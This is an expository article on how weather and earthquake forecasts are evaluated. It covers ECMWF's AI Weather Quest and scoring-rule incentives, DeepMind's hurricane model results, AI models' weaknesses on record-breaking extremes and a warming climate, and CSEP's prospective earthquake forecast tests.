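Much of the gain from correction does not depend on AI. In backtests covering 2016 to 2024, the raw IFS forecasts of temperature and pressure were worse than climatology. Weather services usually correct for this by comparing each run with the model's own past forecasts, not with past observations. If the model is always 2 degrees too warm, the same error is in both the new and past forecasts, so it cancels. This standard correction raised the skill to 0.07–0.10 for temperature and 0.06–0.11 for pressure. Probabilistic bias correction raised those scores by a further 26–37% for temperature and 16–32% for pressure.

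The raw rainfall forecasts had a skill of 0.023, which the standard correction reduced to almost zero and the new method roughly tripled. The IFS scores on the Quest's leaderboards include the standard correction, so part of AI's advantage in rainfall may come from a poor correction of the physics-based forecasts rather than from weakness in the physics.

LP's success also suggests that simple corrections can improve forecasts considerably. For temperature, its method subtracts the IFS's average error over the previous four weeks, then blends the resulting probabilities with those from the standard correction. For rainfall, it skips the subtraction and only blends. In ECMWF's (2026) press release on the winter results, LP's leader, Lu Peng, said that the rainfall method took fewer than 100 lines of extra code and ran in less than ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

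Averaging different models helps because, under a squared penalty, the averaged forecast's penalty equals the average of the separate penalties minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose one model gives a storm a 10% chance, another gives it 50%, and the storm comes. Their penalties are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. The averaged forecast of 30% has a penalty of 0.49. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the storm had not come. The rule also applies to the Quest, because the ranked probability score is a sum of squared penalties.

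A combination can therefore have skill even if none of its members does. In autumn 2025 the physics-based models of six forecasting centers all did worse than climatology on rainfall, but Guan and colleagues report that a combination of them did better. MicroDuet had a skill of 0.06 to 0.07, about twice that of the combination at three weeks and three times at four. In winter MicroDuet was the only entry to beat the combination for all three variables.

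Adding a physics-based model does not always help. One of CMAandFDU's entries averaged three AI models, and another added the IFS. The version with the IFS was better at three weeks but worse at four.

### ECMWF's own AI model

ECMWF's team entered models that forecast without the IFS. One of them, competing as AIFSgaia, is a version of AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's first AI model built for this range. AIFS-SUBS predicts the next day's atmosphere from its state on two successive days, then feeds the prediction back in to forecast the following day. Repeating this with different random noise produces an ensemble. ECMWF's AI model for shorter forecasts would need 168 six-hour steps to reach six weeks, but AIFS-SUBS needs only 42 daily steps, so its errors have fewer steps over which to build up. AIFS-SUBS also covers more of the stratosphere than the shorter-range model.

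Schloer and colleagues first tested AIFS-SUBS on 2007 to 2011, which they had left out of its training data. After the second week, its skill was generally similar to the IFS's. It did better on the rain clouds of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, which it predicted usefully for 33 days, compared with 25 for the IFS. But its training data included years after 2011, so the model may have learned about the climate's trend from years a real forecaster could not have seen. Schloer and colleagues point out that the Quest does not have this problem. The version they entered was trained on data up to 2024, and its forecasts began in August 2025.

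Over the first 29 weeks of live forecasts, AIFS-SUBS had slightly higher average skill than the IFS at both lead times, but the difference was too small to be a clear win. The IFS was better at temperature, the two were about equal on pressure, and AIFS-SUBS was significantly better at rainfall three weeks ahead. AIFS-SUBS also had a significantly higher average than FuXi-S2S, an earlier AI model for this range that CMAandFDU had entered, although FuXi-S2S had the highest rainfall scores.

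The comparison used 200 runs of AIFS-SUBS and 51 of the IFS. By the −1/M rule, the extra runs alone add about 0.015 to the AI model's score, which is a lot when total skill is around 0.04. Equal scores therefore do not show that the models have equal skill per run. The comparison is still fair for someone who needs a forecast, because the ability to make many runs with little energy is one of the AI model's real advantages. Each run uses about 1/200 as much energy as an IFS run, though at a much coarser resolution. On December 4, 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced that the model was providing experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

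### How a bet can win a contest

A global forecast for 13 weeks covers several hundred thousand outcomes for pressure alone, but they are far from independent. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, shifts temperature and rainfall on several continents for months. In its analysis of the first year, ECMWF found particularly strong skill during an El Niño and during recent heat waves. If many outcomes share a cause, a forecaster who is right about the cause will be right about most of them.

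This can reward recklessness. Suppose that every question in a season depends on one shared cause with even odds. If the cause occurs, every answer is yes, and if not, every answer is no. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout, while a bettor says 90%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

| Entrant | If the cause occurs | If it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
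| Bettor (90%) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

The bettor's expected score is much worse, as it must be under a proper scoring rule. Yet the bettor wins half of all seasons, and by a wide margin, so the strategy suits a contestant who cares only about coming first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to "maximize my probability of winning".

Averaging over several seasons makes the bet less attractive. Over four independent seasons, the bettor has to be right at least three times to beat 0.25, because three correct bets and one wrong one average 0.21, while two of each average 0.41. Five of the 16 equally likely sequences of outcomes contain at least three correct bets, so the bettor's chance of winning is about 31%. Over 12 seasons, it falls to about 7%.

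Overconfidence can distort a ranking even if no entrant is betting on purpose. If three of 18 entrants happen to be overconfident, and each leans at random toward one of two sides, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of them leans the right way and finishes ahead of all the honest entrants. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the top score in a large field probably overstates the winner's ability.

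In the Quest, betting on whether El Niño will occur would make little sense, because forecasters already know the state of the Pacific and it changes little in a month. They don't know whether El Niño's usual effects will appear in a given season. An entrant could exaggerate those effects everywhere in its forecasts, or bet that the Arctic stratosphere will suddenly warm and bring cold to northern Europe. These events would determine only some of the outcomes, so the possible gain and loss would both be smaller than in the example.

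### How far the Quest's rules limit betting

Nothing in the results suggests that any team has bet in this way, and several rules make it harder. The overall ranking averages three variables over the whole globe, so a bet on one pattern has little effect in many places. Teams must also forecast every week, so they cannot keep only the weeks that suit them. Each Thursday's forecast starts from new conditions, and a short-lived pattern can change many times in 13 weeks. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over separate periods with different starting dates, and the Quest's four periods come close to this.

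But the periods are not fully independent. El Niño often lasts for most of a year, so one event can influence three or four periods in a row, and the warming trend influences them all. ECMWF also ranks each period separately and honors its top teams, so a bettor trying to win one of those rankings would need to be lucky in only one period. The full-year score, which ECMWF calculates too, is a better guide to skill.

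Betting is easier because ECMWF lets each team enter three models and ranks it by the best one. In the example, a team could enter one model that always forecasts 90% and another that always forecasts 10%. One of them would score 0.01 each season, whatever happened, so the team would always finish ahead of an honest rival. Even if ECMWF ranked teams by their best model's average score over four seasons, the team would still win 10 times in 16, because that is how often one of its two models would be right in at least three of the four seasons.

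Allowing several models is useful because teams learn from comparing them. Publishing the forecasts provides some protection against teams entering pairs of models that make opposite bets, since such pairs would be easy to spot. In the contest's second year, the forecasts become public as soon as the submission window closes (ECMWF 2026, Newsletter 188). Researchers can download all of them and check whether a model's stated probabilities match what happened.

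A lucky bet is unlikely to explain MicroEnsemble's wins. Its model led in the autumn for all three variables at both lead times and won again in winter. It also beat the IFS consistently enough from week to week for the difference to be statistically significant, though the test may overstate the certainty because neighboring weeks are not independent. In November 2025, the model forecast a cold spell in the eastern United States four weeks later that the IFS missed, but this is much weaker evidence because a bettor would have some spectacular successes too.

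The Quest could remove the advantage of opposite bets without limiting what teams submit by having each team choose, before the period begins, the one model that will count toward its ranking. The team's other models would still appear on the leaderboard.

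## Hurricanes and record-breaking weather as tests of generalization

Even the best AI systems barely beat climatology three or four weeks ahead, so there is little skill to examine. Hurricane forecasts for the next five days are far more accurate, and US forecasters check them against outcomes every year. Google DeepMind's hurricane model has done very well in this live test. But a storm can be new to a model without being unusual. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI models can also predict weather more extreme than any in their training data. They have removed strong storms from that data, examined record-breaking events separately, and measured how well models perform in a warmer climate.

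### How an AI weather model makes a forecast

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and forecast in steps, as AIFS-SUBS does. For example, Choi and Hong trained Astra, described in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026), on data from 1979 to 2019. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at four successive times and predicts the state six hours later, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to ERA5.

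A physics-based model also forecasts in steps, but it calculates each step from equations for motion, heat and moisture. The basic equations hold for a storm of any strength. An AI model has only the relationships learned from its training data, and these may not hold for a storm stronger than any in that data.

### DeepMind's model at the National Hurricane Center

In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center used AI models in its routine forecasting for the first time. One was a new hurricane model from Google DeepMind, which the Center had helped develop, according to the National Weather Service.

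Every six hours, the Center forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with the "best track", its final reconstruction of the storm's path and strength. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores the official forecasts and the models on the same cases. If a model run finishes too late for the forecasters to use, the report uses the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength. This keeps the test close to what forecasters could have known at the time.

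The table shows average errors for 2025, converted to kilometers and kilometers per hour. HAFS is a US physics-based model built for hurricanes, and GFS is the main US global model. The baseline in the last row uses only a storm's recent behavior and the records of past storms.

| Forecaster | Atlantic track, 3 days | Atlantic track, 5 days | Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | Atlantic wind, 3 days | Eastern Pacific wind, 3 days |
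|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 123 | 321 | 84 | 162 | 27 | 24 |
| Official forecast | 151 | 312 | 97 | 207 | 27 | 19 |
| HAFS | 198 | 334 | 158 | 302 | 30 | 26 |
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 190 | 323 | 131 | 252 | 55 | 38 |
| GFS | 238 | 671 | 145 | 295 | 48 | 32 |
| Baseline | 544 | 794 | 428 | 748 | 57 | 36 |

DeepMind's model was the best individual model for predicting storm tracks. Its error three days ahead was 35% smaller than that of ECMWF's physics-based model in the Atlantic and 36% smaller in the eastern Pacific. It also beat the official forecast at that range in both oceans. It was clearly better than the official forecast at five days in the Pacific, but slightly worse in the Atlantic.

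The wind forecasts from DeepMind's model were less impressive. In the Atlantic they were about as good as the official forecasts, in a year when storm strength was unusually hard to predict. In the Pacific they were worse than the official ones. At five days, their error there was 31 km/h, compared with 22 km/h for HAFS.

These averages come from few storms. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, five of which became hurricanes. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's model was not yet available. The three-day track errors come from 103 forecasts in the Atlantic and 87 in the Pacific, and the five-day errors from 59 and 49. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also share much of their error. If 15 of the 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts were for one long-lived storm, an extra 200 km of error on each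 would raise the average by about 51 km, much more than the 9 km gap between DeepMind's model and the official forecast.

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center could see the output of DeepMind's model, so the accuracy of their official forecasts is partly due to the model and can't serve as a purely human baseline. According to NOAA, the Center's parent agency, the model had the best track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica at Category 5 in October 2025. The official forecast was nearly as good. Four days before landfall, it placed a major hurricane over western Jamaica with an error of about 20 km.

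### The Nature paper and the 2026 season

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners published a paper on the model in *Nature*. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company compares this gain to about a decade of progress. The developers trained the model on global weather data and on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, so it learned from measured storm strengths as well as a coarse weather grid. It can now produce 1,000 possible futures for each storm, up from 50 in 2025.

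The results for 2023 and 2024 come from a backtest, so the live 2025 season is cleaner evidence. The model showed an advantage in both, though its live advantage was smaller for wind than for tracks. Several people who score forecasts for the Center, including Cangialosi and Martinez, also co-wrote the paper. The Center's long-established scoring procedure leaves them little room to favor the model, but an outside check would still be useful.

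The model did even better on tracks in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives combined results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than every other publicly available model and beat the official forecasts by up to 30% at five days. Its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, but a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

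The 2026 figures provide little evidence about Atlantic hurricanes because the Atlantic had no hurricane until October 7, a month after these results end (WeatherNation, *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up*, 2026). The Atlantic finished the season with ten named storms and one hurricane, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes.

Average error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is from one update to the next, which matters to forecasters. The Center changes its forecasts gradually, because people deciding whether to evacuate need to know that a shift is not about to reverse. Local 10 notes that the Center accepts some loss of accuracy in return for this steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts were more accurate overall than the official ones but shifted far more between updates.

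### What success on new storms proves

As in any prospective test, a model that forecasts a live hurricane season well can't have memorized the outcomes, and nobody can have chosen the model version with hindsight. Good forecasts also show that the model knows more than base rates. In 2025, the three-day track error of DeepMind's model was 77% smaller than the baseline's in the Atlantic and 80% smaller in the eastern Pacific, so the model must have learned a good deal about how the surrounding atmosphere steers a storm.

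But these new storms were not necessarily different in kind from earlier ones. Melissa was rare, but the historical record contains many other Category 5 hurricanes. The 2026 Pacific season set a record for accumulated cyclone energy, which measures the strength and duration of all the storms in a season. Its total of 359.5 was 13% above the old record, but this does not mean that any single storm was unprecedented. The central pressure of Hurricane Polo, one of that year's three Category 5 Pacific hurricanes, fell to 892 millibars, but Hurricane Patricia's had fallen lower in 2015.

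A model could therefore do well in both seasons by applying patterns from strong storms in its training data to other strong storms. This is still generalization, and it is most of what forecasters need in an ordinary year. But it doesn't show how well the model would forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

The most direct way to test whether a model can forecast unfamiliar storms is to remove a known kind of storm from its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of NVIDIA's FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version learned from all the data. For another, the researchers removed all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 (winds of at least 178 km/h) worldwide. They then tested the versions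 on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained only on weaker cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. It predicted that a storm would develop, but usually no stronger than about Category 2. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model cannot extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

Comparison with the version trained on all the data makes this conclusion much more convincing. FourCastNet uses a fairly coarse grid and tends to smooth out sharp features, so it might underestimate any intense storm. But both versions share those weaknesses, so the weaknesses cannot explain the difference between them. The similar scores on global weather also show that an ordinary benchmark could easily fail to reveal the problem, because Category 5 storms cover so little of the globe, on so few days, that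 failing on all of them barely changes an average.

The same study contains the best evidence that models can apply what they learn in one region to another. Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The resulting models still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that ocean, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly reveal the region, so a model could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

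This result suggests that the model can forecast a coast's first Category 5 storm, because it has trained on storms that strong elsewhere. It doesn't show whether the model could forecast a storm stronger than any in the global record.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather provides a test of generalization that does not require retraining a model. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared ECMWF's physics-based model with versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three AI models that equal or beat it on many standard benchmarks. They tested the models on heat, cold and wind more extreme than any at the same location during the AI models' training years.

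On these records, the physics-based model did better than the AI models at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold. Their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by more, as one would expect if the models' forecasts stay close to the range of their training data.

However, selecting events by outcome can make a comparison misleading. Suppose a station's record is 40°C and one day reaches 42°C. A forecaster who predicts 42°C every day will look perfect if the test includes only days that broke the record. Such a test would favor a model biased toward extremes over an unbiased one. The study's count of predicted records helps address this problem because it shows that the AI models forecast too few records overall, not only on the days when records occurred.

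A second explanation for the errors is that some training methods blur extremes, whether or not they are unprecedented. Suppose a storm with winds of 200 km/h is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the town it misses will have winds of 40 km/h. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 120 km/h for both towns, though neither will have winds of that speed. Training that penalizes squared errors several steps ahead encourages this kind of averaging.

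ECMWF's own tests suggest that this matters for cyclones. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* reports that a model trained on sequences of several steps predicted tracks well but greatly underestimated storms' strength. A model trained without those sequences kept most of the track accuracy, and its strength forecasts were about as good as those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and better beyond 36 hours. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction applied to a model's output. According to Local 10, it cut the strength errors of ECMWF's AI model to about a third in a backtest on 2025 storms.

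Blurring and unfamiliarity call for different solutions. An ensemble can avoid blurring by having the full storm hit each town in half of its runs, and Choi and Hong show that individual runs of Astra keep storms sharp where several single-forecast models smooth them out. But a model that has never learned how a record-breaking storm behaves may still get its strength wrong in every run. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi date from 2022 and 2023 and give single forecasts, so both problems probably contributed to the errors in the record study. Repeating the study with the newest ensemble models would show how much of the gap remains.

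### A pull toward the climate of the training years

As the climate warms, ordinary winters also differ more from the training data. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) tested FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather on December to February temperatures from 2020 to 2025, over all land except Antarctica and Greenland. Their training data ended in 2015 and 2017, respectively, and the average training year was about 25 years before the test period.

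FourCastNet's forecasts were on average 0.35°C colder than ERA5 two days ahead and 0.45°C colder nine days ahead. Pangu's were 0.26°C and 0.07°C colder, respectively. Landsberg and Barnes then searched ERA5 for the five-year period that most resembled each model's forecasts. The closest matches were typically 15 to 20 years before the forecast period, and 20 to 25 years before it in the eastern United States.

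The errors were largest for the hottest forecasts. FourCastNet's hottest 10% of nine-day forecasts were 0.91°C too cold, while its coldest 10% had almost no bias. Pangu's hottest forecasts were 0.34°C too cold, and its coldest were 0.12°C too warm. Landsberg and Barnes point out that the training data contain two to three times as many examples of today's cold extremes as of today's hot ones.

Blurring may explain part of this pattern too, since it makes hot forecasts too cold and cold forecasts too warm. If blurring affected both ends equally and the rest of the error were a uniform shift, Pangu's errors would consist of a 0.11°C shift toward cold and a 0.23°C blurring effect at each end. For FourCastNet, both would be about 0.45°C. On these assumptions, both models are pulled toward an older climate, but by less than their errors on hot days suggest. The models also started from US weather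 analyses, while the researchers scored them against ERA5, so a consistent difference between the two datasets could add to the apparent bias.

An AI climate model called ACE2 is a useful check because it receives the carbon dioxide level as an input. Its training data covered 1940 to 1995 and most of 2011 to 2022, and Landsberg and Barnes tested it on the years between. It was 0.35°C too cold on average, and its temperatures resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. The training data included years warmer than the test period, so ACE2 did not have to extrapolate to a hotter climate. Its error looks more like a pull toward the average of the training data, most of which came from colder decades. The bias was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed the most.

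Landsberg and Barnes also cite a 2024 study in which AI weather models made forecasts from conditions in 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The forecasts were generally too warm for 1955, slightly too cold for 2023 and much too cold for 2049. A constant bias would not switch from warm to cold, so this pattern strongly supports the idea that the models' forecasts are biased toward the climate of their training data.

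A bias of less than a degree matters little for most forecasts nine days ahead, which are often wrong by several degrees, but it matters more for forecasts of rare heat. If daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 4°C, a day has a 2.3% chance of exceeding a threshold two standard deviations above average. A model that is 0.9°C too cold would put the chance at 1.3%, little more than half the true figure.

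### Updating a model as the climate changes

One response is to keep correcting the model after its original training. In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026), Xiong, Hu and colleagues trained Aurora, a weather model with 1.3 billion parameters, on data from 1959 to 1968, then ran it through 1969 to 2022 in chronological order. The system could learn from each forecast's outcome before making later forecasts, but never from outcomes that had not yet occurred.

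The method leaves Aurora's original weights unchanged and adds two corrections. One depends on the current state of the atmosphere. The other is based on a running record of errors that persist in the same place, such as a region that is always forecast too cold. The system adjusts how much this record counts for each variable.

The unmodified model's temperature errors tended to be larger when the temperature pattern had moved further from that of the early training years, and the corrections helped more at those times. For six-hour forecasts, the corrections reduced the average squared error by 59% for a standard measure of air pressure patterns, by 9% for temperature about 1.5 km above the ground, and by less than 1% for one component of the wind. Across all 69 variables and lead times of up to three days, they gave an average squared error 4% lower than the best competing adaptation method.

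This is good evidence that a model can follow a gradual change in climate without complete retraining. However, the original training data covered only ten years, far less than current models use, so the gains may be smaller for a model already trained on four decades. Updating also requires data from the new conditions. Errors in forecasts of nine unusually warm winters can be used to correct the forecast of the tenth, but there are no such errors to draw on for the first storm of an unprecedented strength.

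Sun and colleagues suggest changing the training data instead. Physics-based models can simulate storms stronger than any on record, and an AI model could learn from these simulations. The AI model would then depend on how accurately the physics-based model simulates storms that nobody has observed.

### Reporting results by novelty

A prospective test could measure both kinds of generalization if testers reported how unusual each event was compared with the model's training data. Before the season, developers would publish which years the model was trained on and either freeze the model or record every update. Testers could then find the highest and lowest values at each location in the training data, the strongest cyclone in each ocean, and the strongest cyclone anywhere.

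A report could separate hurricanes into three groups: those within the range of strength already seen in the same ocean, those stronger than any seen there but no stronger than storms seen elsewhere, and those stronger than any in the training data. If the results of Sun and colleagues hold for newer models, errors should be somewhat larger for the second group and much larger for the third. Most years would have no storms in the third group, so testers would have to combine many seasons or continue to rely on experiments that withhold strong storms from training.

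Temperature records are much more common. In an unchanging climate with independent years, the chance that a year's hottest day is hotter than any day in the previous 39 years is 1 in 40. In a network of 5,000 stations with 40 years of data, about 125 would set a new record each year, and a warming climate produces more. A single heat wave can break dozens of records at once, so testers should count heat waves as well as stations when they judge how certain a result is.

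The test should score every day, not only record-setting days, so that it doesn't reward exaggerated forecasts. One suitable rule is the CRPS restricted to temperatures above the old record. Suppose the record is 40°C. If the temperature reaches 42°C, a single-value forecast of 39°C gets a penalty of 2 and a forecast of 41°C gets a penalty of 1. If it reaches only 35°C, the 39°C forecast gets no penalty and the 41°C forecast gets a penalty of 1. A forecaster who predicts a record every day is therefore penalized on every day that doesn't set one.

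Testers would also need to run a physics-based model on the same days, because unusual weather may be harder for every system. Suppose an AI model's average error is 1.8°C on days within the range of its training data, against 2.0°C for the physics-based model. If the errors rise to 3.6°C and 3.0°C on days outside that range, the AI model's error goes from 10% lower than the physics-based model's to 20% higher. If only 1% of days fell outside the range, the AI model's overall average error would still be almost 10% lower.

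## Earthquake forecasts registered before the earthquakes

A hurricane forecast can be checked within days, but a seismologist may wait decades for a predicted earthquake, and others may then dispute whether it fits the prediction. This happened with a famous 1980s prediction for Parkfield, California. Since 2006, seismologists have tried to prevent such disputes by registering forecasts and agreeing on how to score them before a test begins.

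### The Parkfield prediction

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the San Andreas Fault near the village of Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average gap was about 22 years, which suggested that the next earthquake would come around 1988. In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast that it would come within five years of that date, and a national panel endorsed the forecast.

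The window closed in 1993 without a significant earthquake near Parkfield. A magnitude 6 earthquake struck there in 2004. According to CISN, California's seismic monitoring network, it ruptured the fault toward the northwest, the opposite direction from the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966. It also had no foreshocks, whereas a magnitude 5 shock came 17 minutes before both the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible.

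Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, reject the view that the 1985 prediction was right but late. They argue that a simple model with no special theory of Parkfield would also have led people to expect the 2004 earthquake. They also argue that the prediction was so vague in several respects that an earthquake fitting its general description could easily have occurred by chance.

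The miss is fairly strong evidence against the model behind the prediction. If such earthquakes came at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of none in the nine years from 1985 to 1993 would be e^(−9/22), or 66%. Under the prediction, it was 5%, so the miss was about 13 times as likely under random timing. But one stretch of fault allows such a test only once in a generation. The prediction was based on the theory that a fault segment repeatedly produces similar earthquakes, and modified versions of that theory have survived. Jackson and Kagan point out that these have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to refute.

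### RELM and the Collaboratory

In the early 2000s, the Southern California Earthquake Center and the US Geological Survey set up the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models project, or RELM. Modelers had to submit their forecasts for California before January 1, 2006, and could not change them during the five-year test that followed. *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) counts 19 forecasts, of which 13 covered only mainshocks and six included aftershocks.

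RELM grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). By 2018, CSEP was testing more than 400 models and model versions at centers in California, New Zealand, Japan and Europe (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018, *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*). Before each experiment, the participants agree on the region, the magnitude range, the tests and the earthquake catalogue that will supply the outcomes. If a model updates its forecast every day, the modelers submit the program itself, and the center runs it automatically. The center also keeps a copy of the earthquake data so that later revisions to the catalogue don't change the result.

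Schorlemmer and colleagues explain that even a careful backtest is not enough. Modelers who leave the test years out of the data can still remember what happened in them, and that knowledge can unconsciously influence their choices.

The automation sometimes failed. The New Zealand center was not loading the current catalogue when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Kaikōura in November 2016, so it issued no forecasts for the aftershocks. Rhoades, Christophersen and colleagues later ran the unchanged models on corrected data, as reported in *Highlights from the first ten years of the New Zealand earthquake forecast testing center* (2018). This kept hindsight out of the models but gave them better data than were available at the time. In the first 24 hours after the magnitude 7.1 Darfield earthquake of 2010, for example, the real-time catalogue listed six aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or more,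 compared with 20 in the finished one.

### How to score a map of expected earthquakes

A CSEP forecast divides a region into small cells and gives the expected number of earthquakes in each cell and magnitude range over a stated period. In California, the cells measure 0.1 degrees on each side (about 11 km from north to south), and the magnitude ranges are 0.1 wide, starting at 4.95. With 7,682 cells and 41 magnitude ranges, a forecast for the whole state consists of about 315,000 numbers, nearly all close to zero.

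The standard tests assume that earthquakes occur independently. If a forecast expects λ earthquakes in a cell, the probability of observing ω is then

P(ω) = λ^ω e^(−λ) / ω!

Its logarithm, −λ + ω ln λ − ln(ω!), is the cell's log-likelihood, and the sum over all cells is the log-likelihood of the whole forecast. Higher is better. Three tests ask whether the observed earthquakes are plausible if the forecast is right:

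- **Number.** The tester compares the observed total with the expected total. A forecast of 40 earthquakes passes if roughly 28 to 53 occur.
- **Location.** The tester rescales the forecast to the observed total, so that only its geographical pattern matters, and calculates the log-likelihood of the actual locations. A computer then draws thousands of imaginary sets of earthquakes from the forecast. The forecast fails if the real set scores lower than about 95% of the imaginary ones.
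- **Likelihood.** This works in the same way but uses locations and magnitudes together.

To compare two forecasts, A and B, the tester subtracts one log-likelihood from the other and divides by the number of earthquakes, N. The ln(ω!) terms cancel, leaving the information gain per earthquake:

gain of A over B = (1/N) Σ ln(λ_A / λ_B) − (N_A − N_B)/N

The sum runs over the earthquakes, using each forecast's rate in the cell and magnitude step where each earthquake occurred. N_A and N_B are the total numbers of earthquakes expected under forecasts A and B.

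Suppose 20 earthquakes occurred and both forecasts had an expected total of 20, but A's rate was twice B's in every cell where an earthquake occurred. The second term is zero, so the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. This makes the observed record 2^20, or about a million, times as probable under A as under B. Doubling B's rate everywhere would not give A this gain, because A's expected total would then be 40 and its gain would be 0.69 − 1, or −0.31.

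Information gain is a form of the logarithmic score, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Strader and colleagues give the example of ALM, a forecast that concentrated its expected earthquakes in small areas. ALM had the best score of any forecast for eight of the 29 mainshocks in California from 2006 to 2015, and the worst for eleven. For a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off the north coast in 2014, its log-likelihood was nearly twice as negative as its competitors'. If a competitor had given a chance of one in 1,000, a log-likelihood twice as negative would mean one in a million.

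### Long-range forecasts in three countries

The best RELM forecast was HKJ, named after its developers, Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson. It takes the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above since 1981, spreads each one over the surrounding area, and assumes that larger earthquakes will follow the same pattern. Strader and colleagues found that HKJ performed significantly better from 2006 to 2015 than two official US forecasts that rely more on geological faults and ground deformation. The official forecasts had an advantage because their developers finished them after the test period had begun.

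Researchers then tried to improve HKJ by combining it with other forecasts. They fitted 16 hybrids to the 2006–2010 earthquakes. Even after a penalty for the extra parameters, several had gains of about 0.2 over HKJ, and one had a gain of more than 0.5. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, tested the hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more from 2011 to 2020. None was significantly better than HKJ. The hybrids were introduced in a 2014 paper, so a few years of the test period may already have passed when they were built, but that could only have helped the hybrids.

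HKJ outperformed the other forecasts, but like all of them it predicted too many earthquakes, and it also failed the location and likelihood tests. The only statewide forecast that passed the likelihood test was less informative than HKJ. A forecast can therefore pass because it is vague, even when a better one fails.

Some of these failures come from assuming that earthquakes are independent. California had 83 earthquakes of this size in the 1990s, 53 in the next decade and 40 in the one after that. Bayona and colleagues estimate that the count per decade has a standard deviation of about 18. If earthquakes were independent and averaged 50 per decade, it would be about 7. Clustering also affects the location test. The six cells that had more than one earthquake between 2011 and 2020 account for 39% of HKJ's location score.

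*Prospective CSEP evaluation of 1-day, 3-month, and 5-year earthquake forecasts* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best five-year forecasts for Italy used faults and historical earthquakes, while some forecasts based only on instrumental records did poorly. *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to ten years. The rankings were stable, and the best models again used faults and more than a century of records, but no model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space. In California, by contrast, a forecast based on recent small earthquakes did best, so the best method may differ between countries.

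New Zealand had 235 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more between 2008 and 2017, a surprisingly active decade. A uniform forecast, with the same rate everywhere, beat the national seismic hazard model with a gain of 0.35 ± 0.11. Rhoades and colleagues say this happened because the hazard model covered only mainshocks and because the Darfield earthquake and its aftershocks, 54 of the 235, struck the Canterbury region, where earthquakes had been rare. The uniform forecast's gain was about 0.7 in the first five years, which included most of that sequence, and −0.05 in the next five. On the 49 mainshocks alone, the hazard model did better.

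One unexpected mainshock among the 235 earthquakes triggered dozens of the others and decided the result. The margin of ±0.11 looks small because the calculation treats all 235 as independent evidence.

### How few large earthquakes a decade supplies

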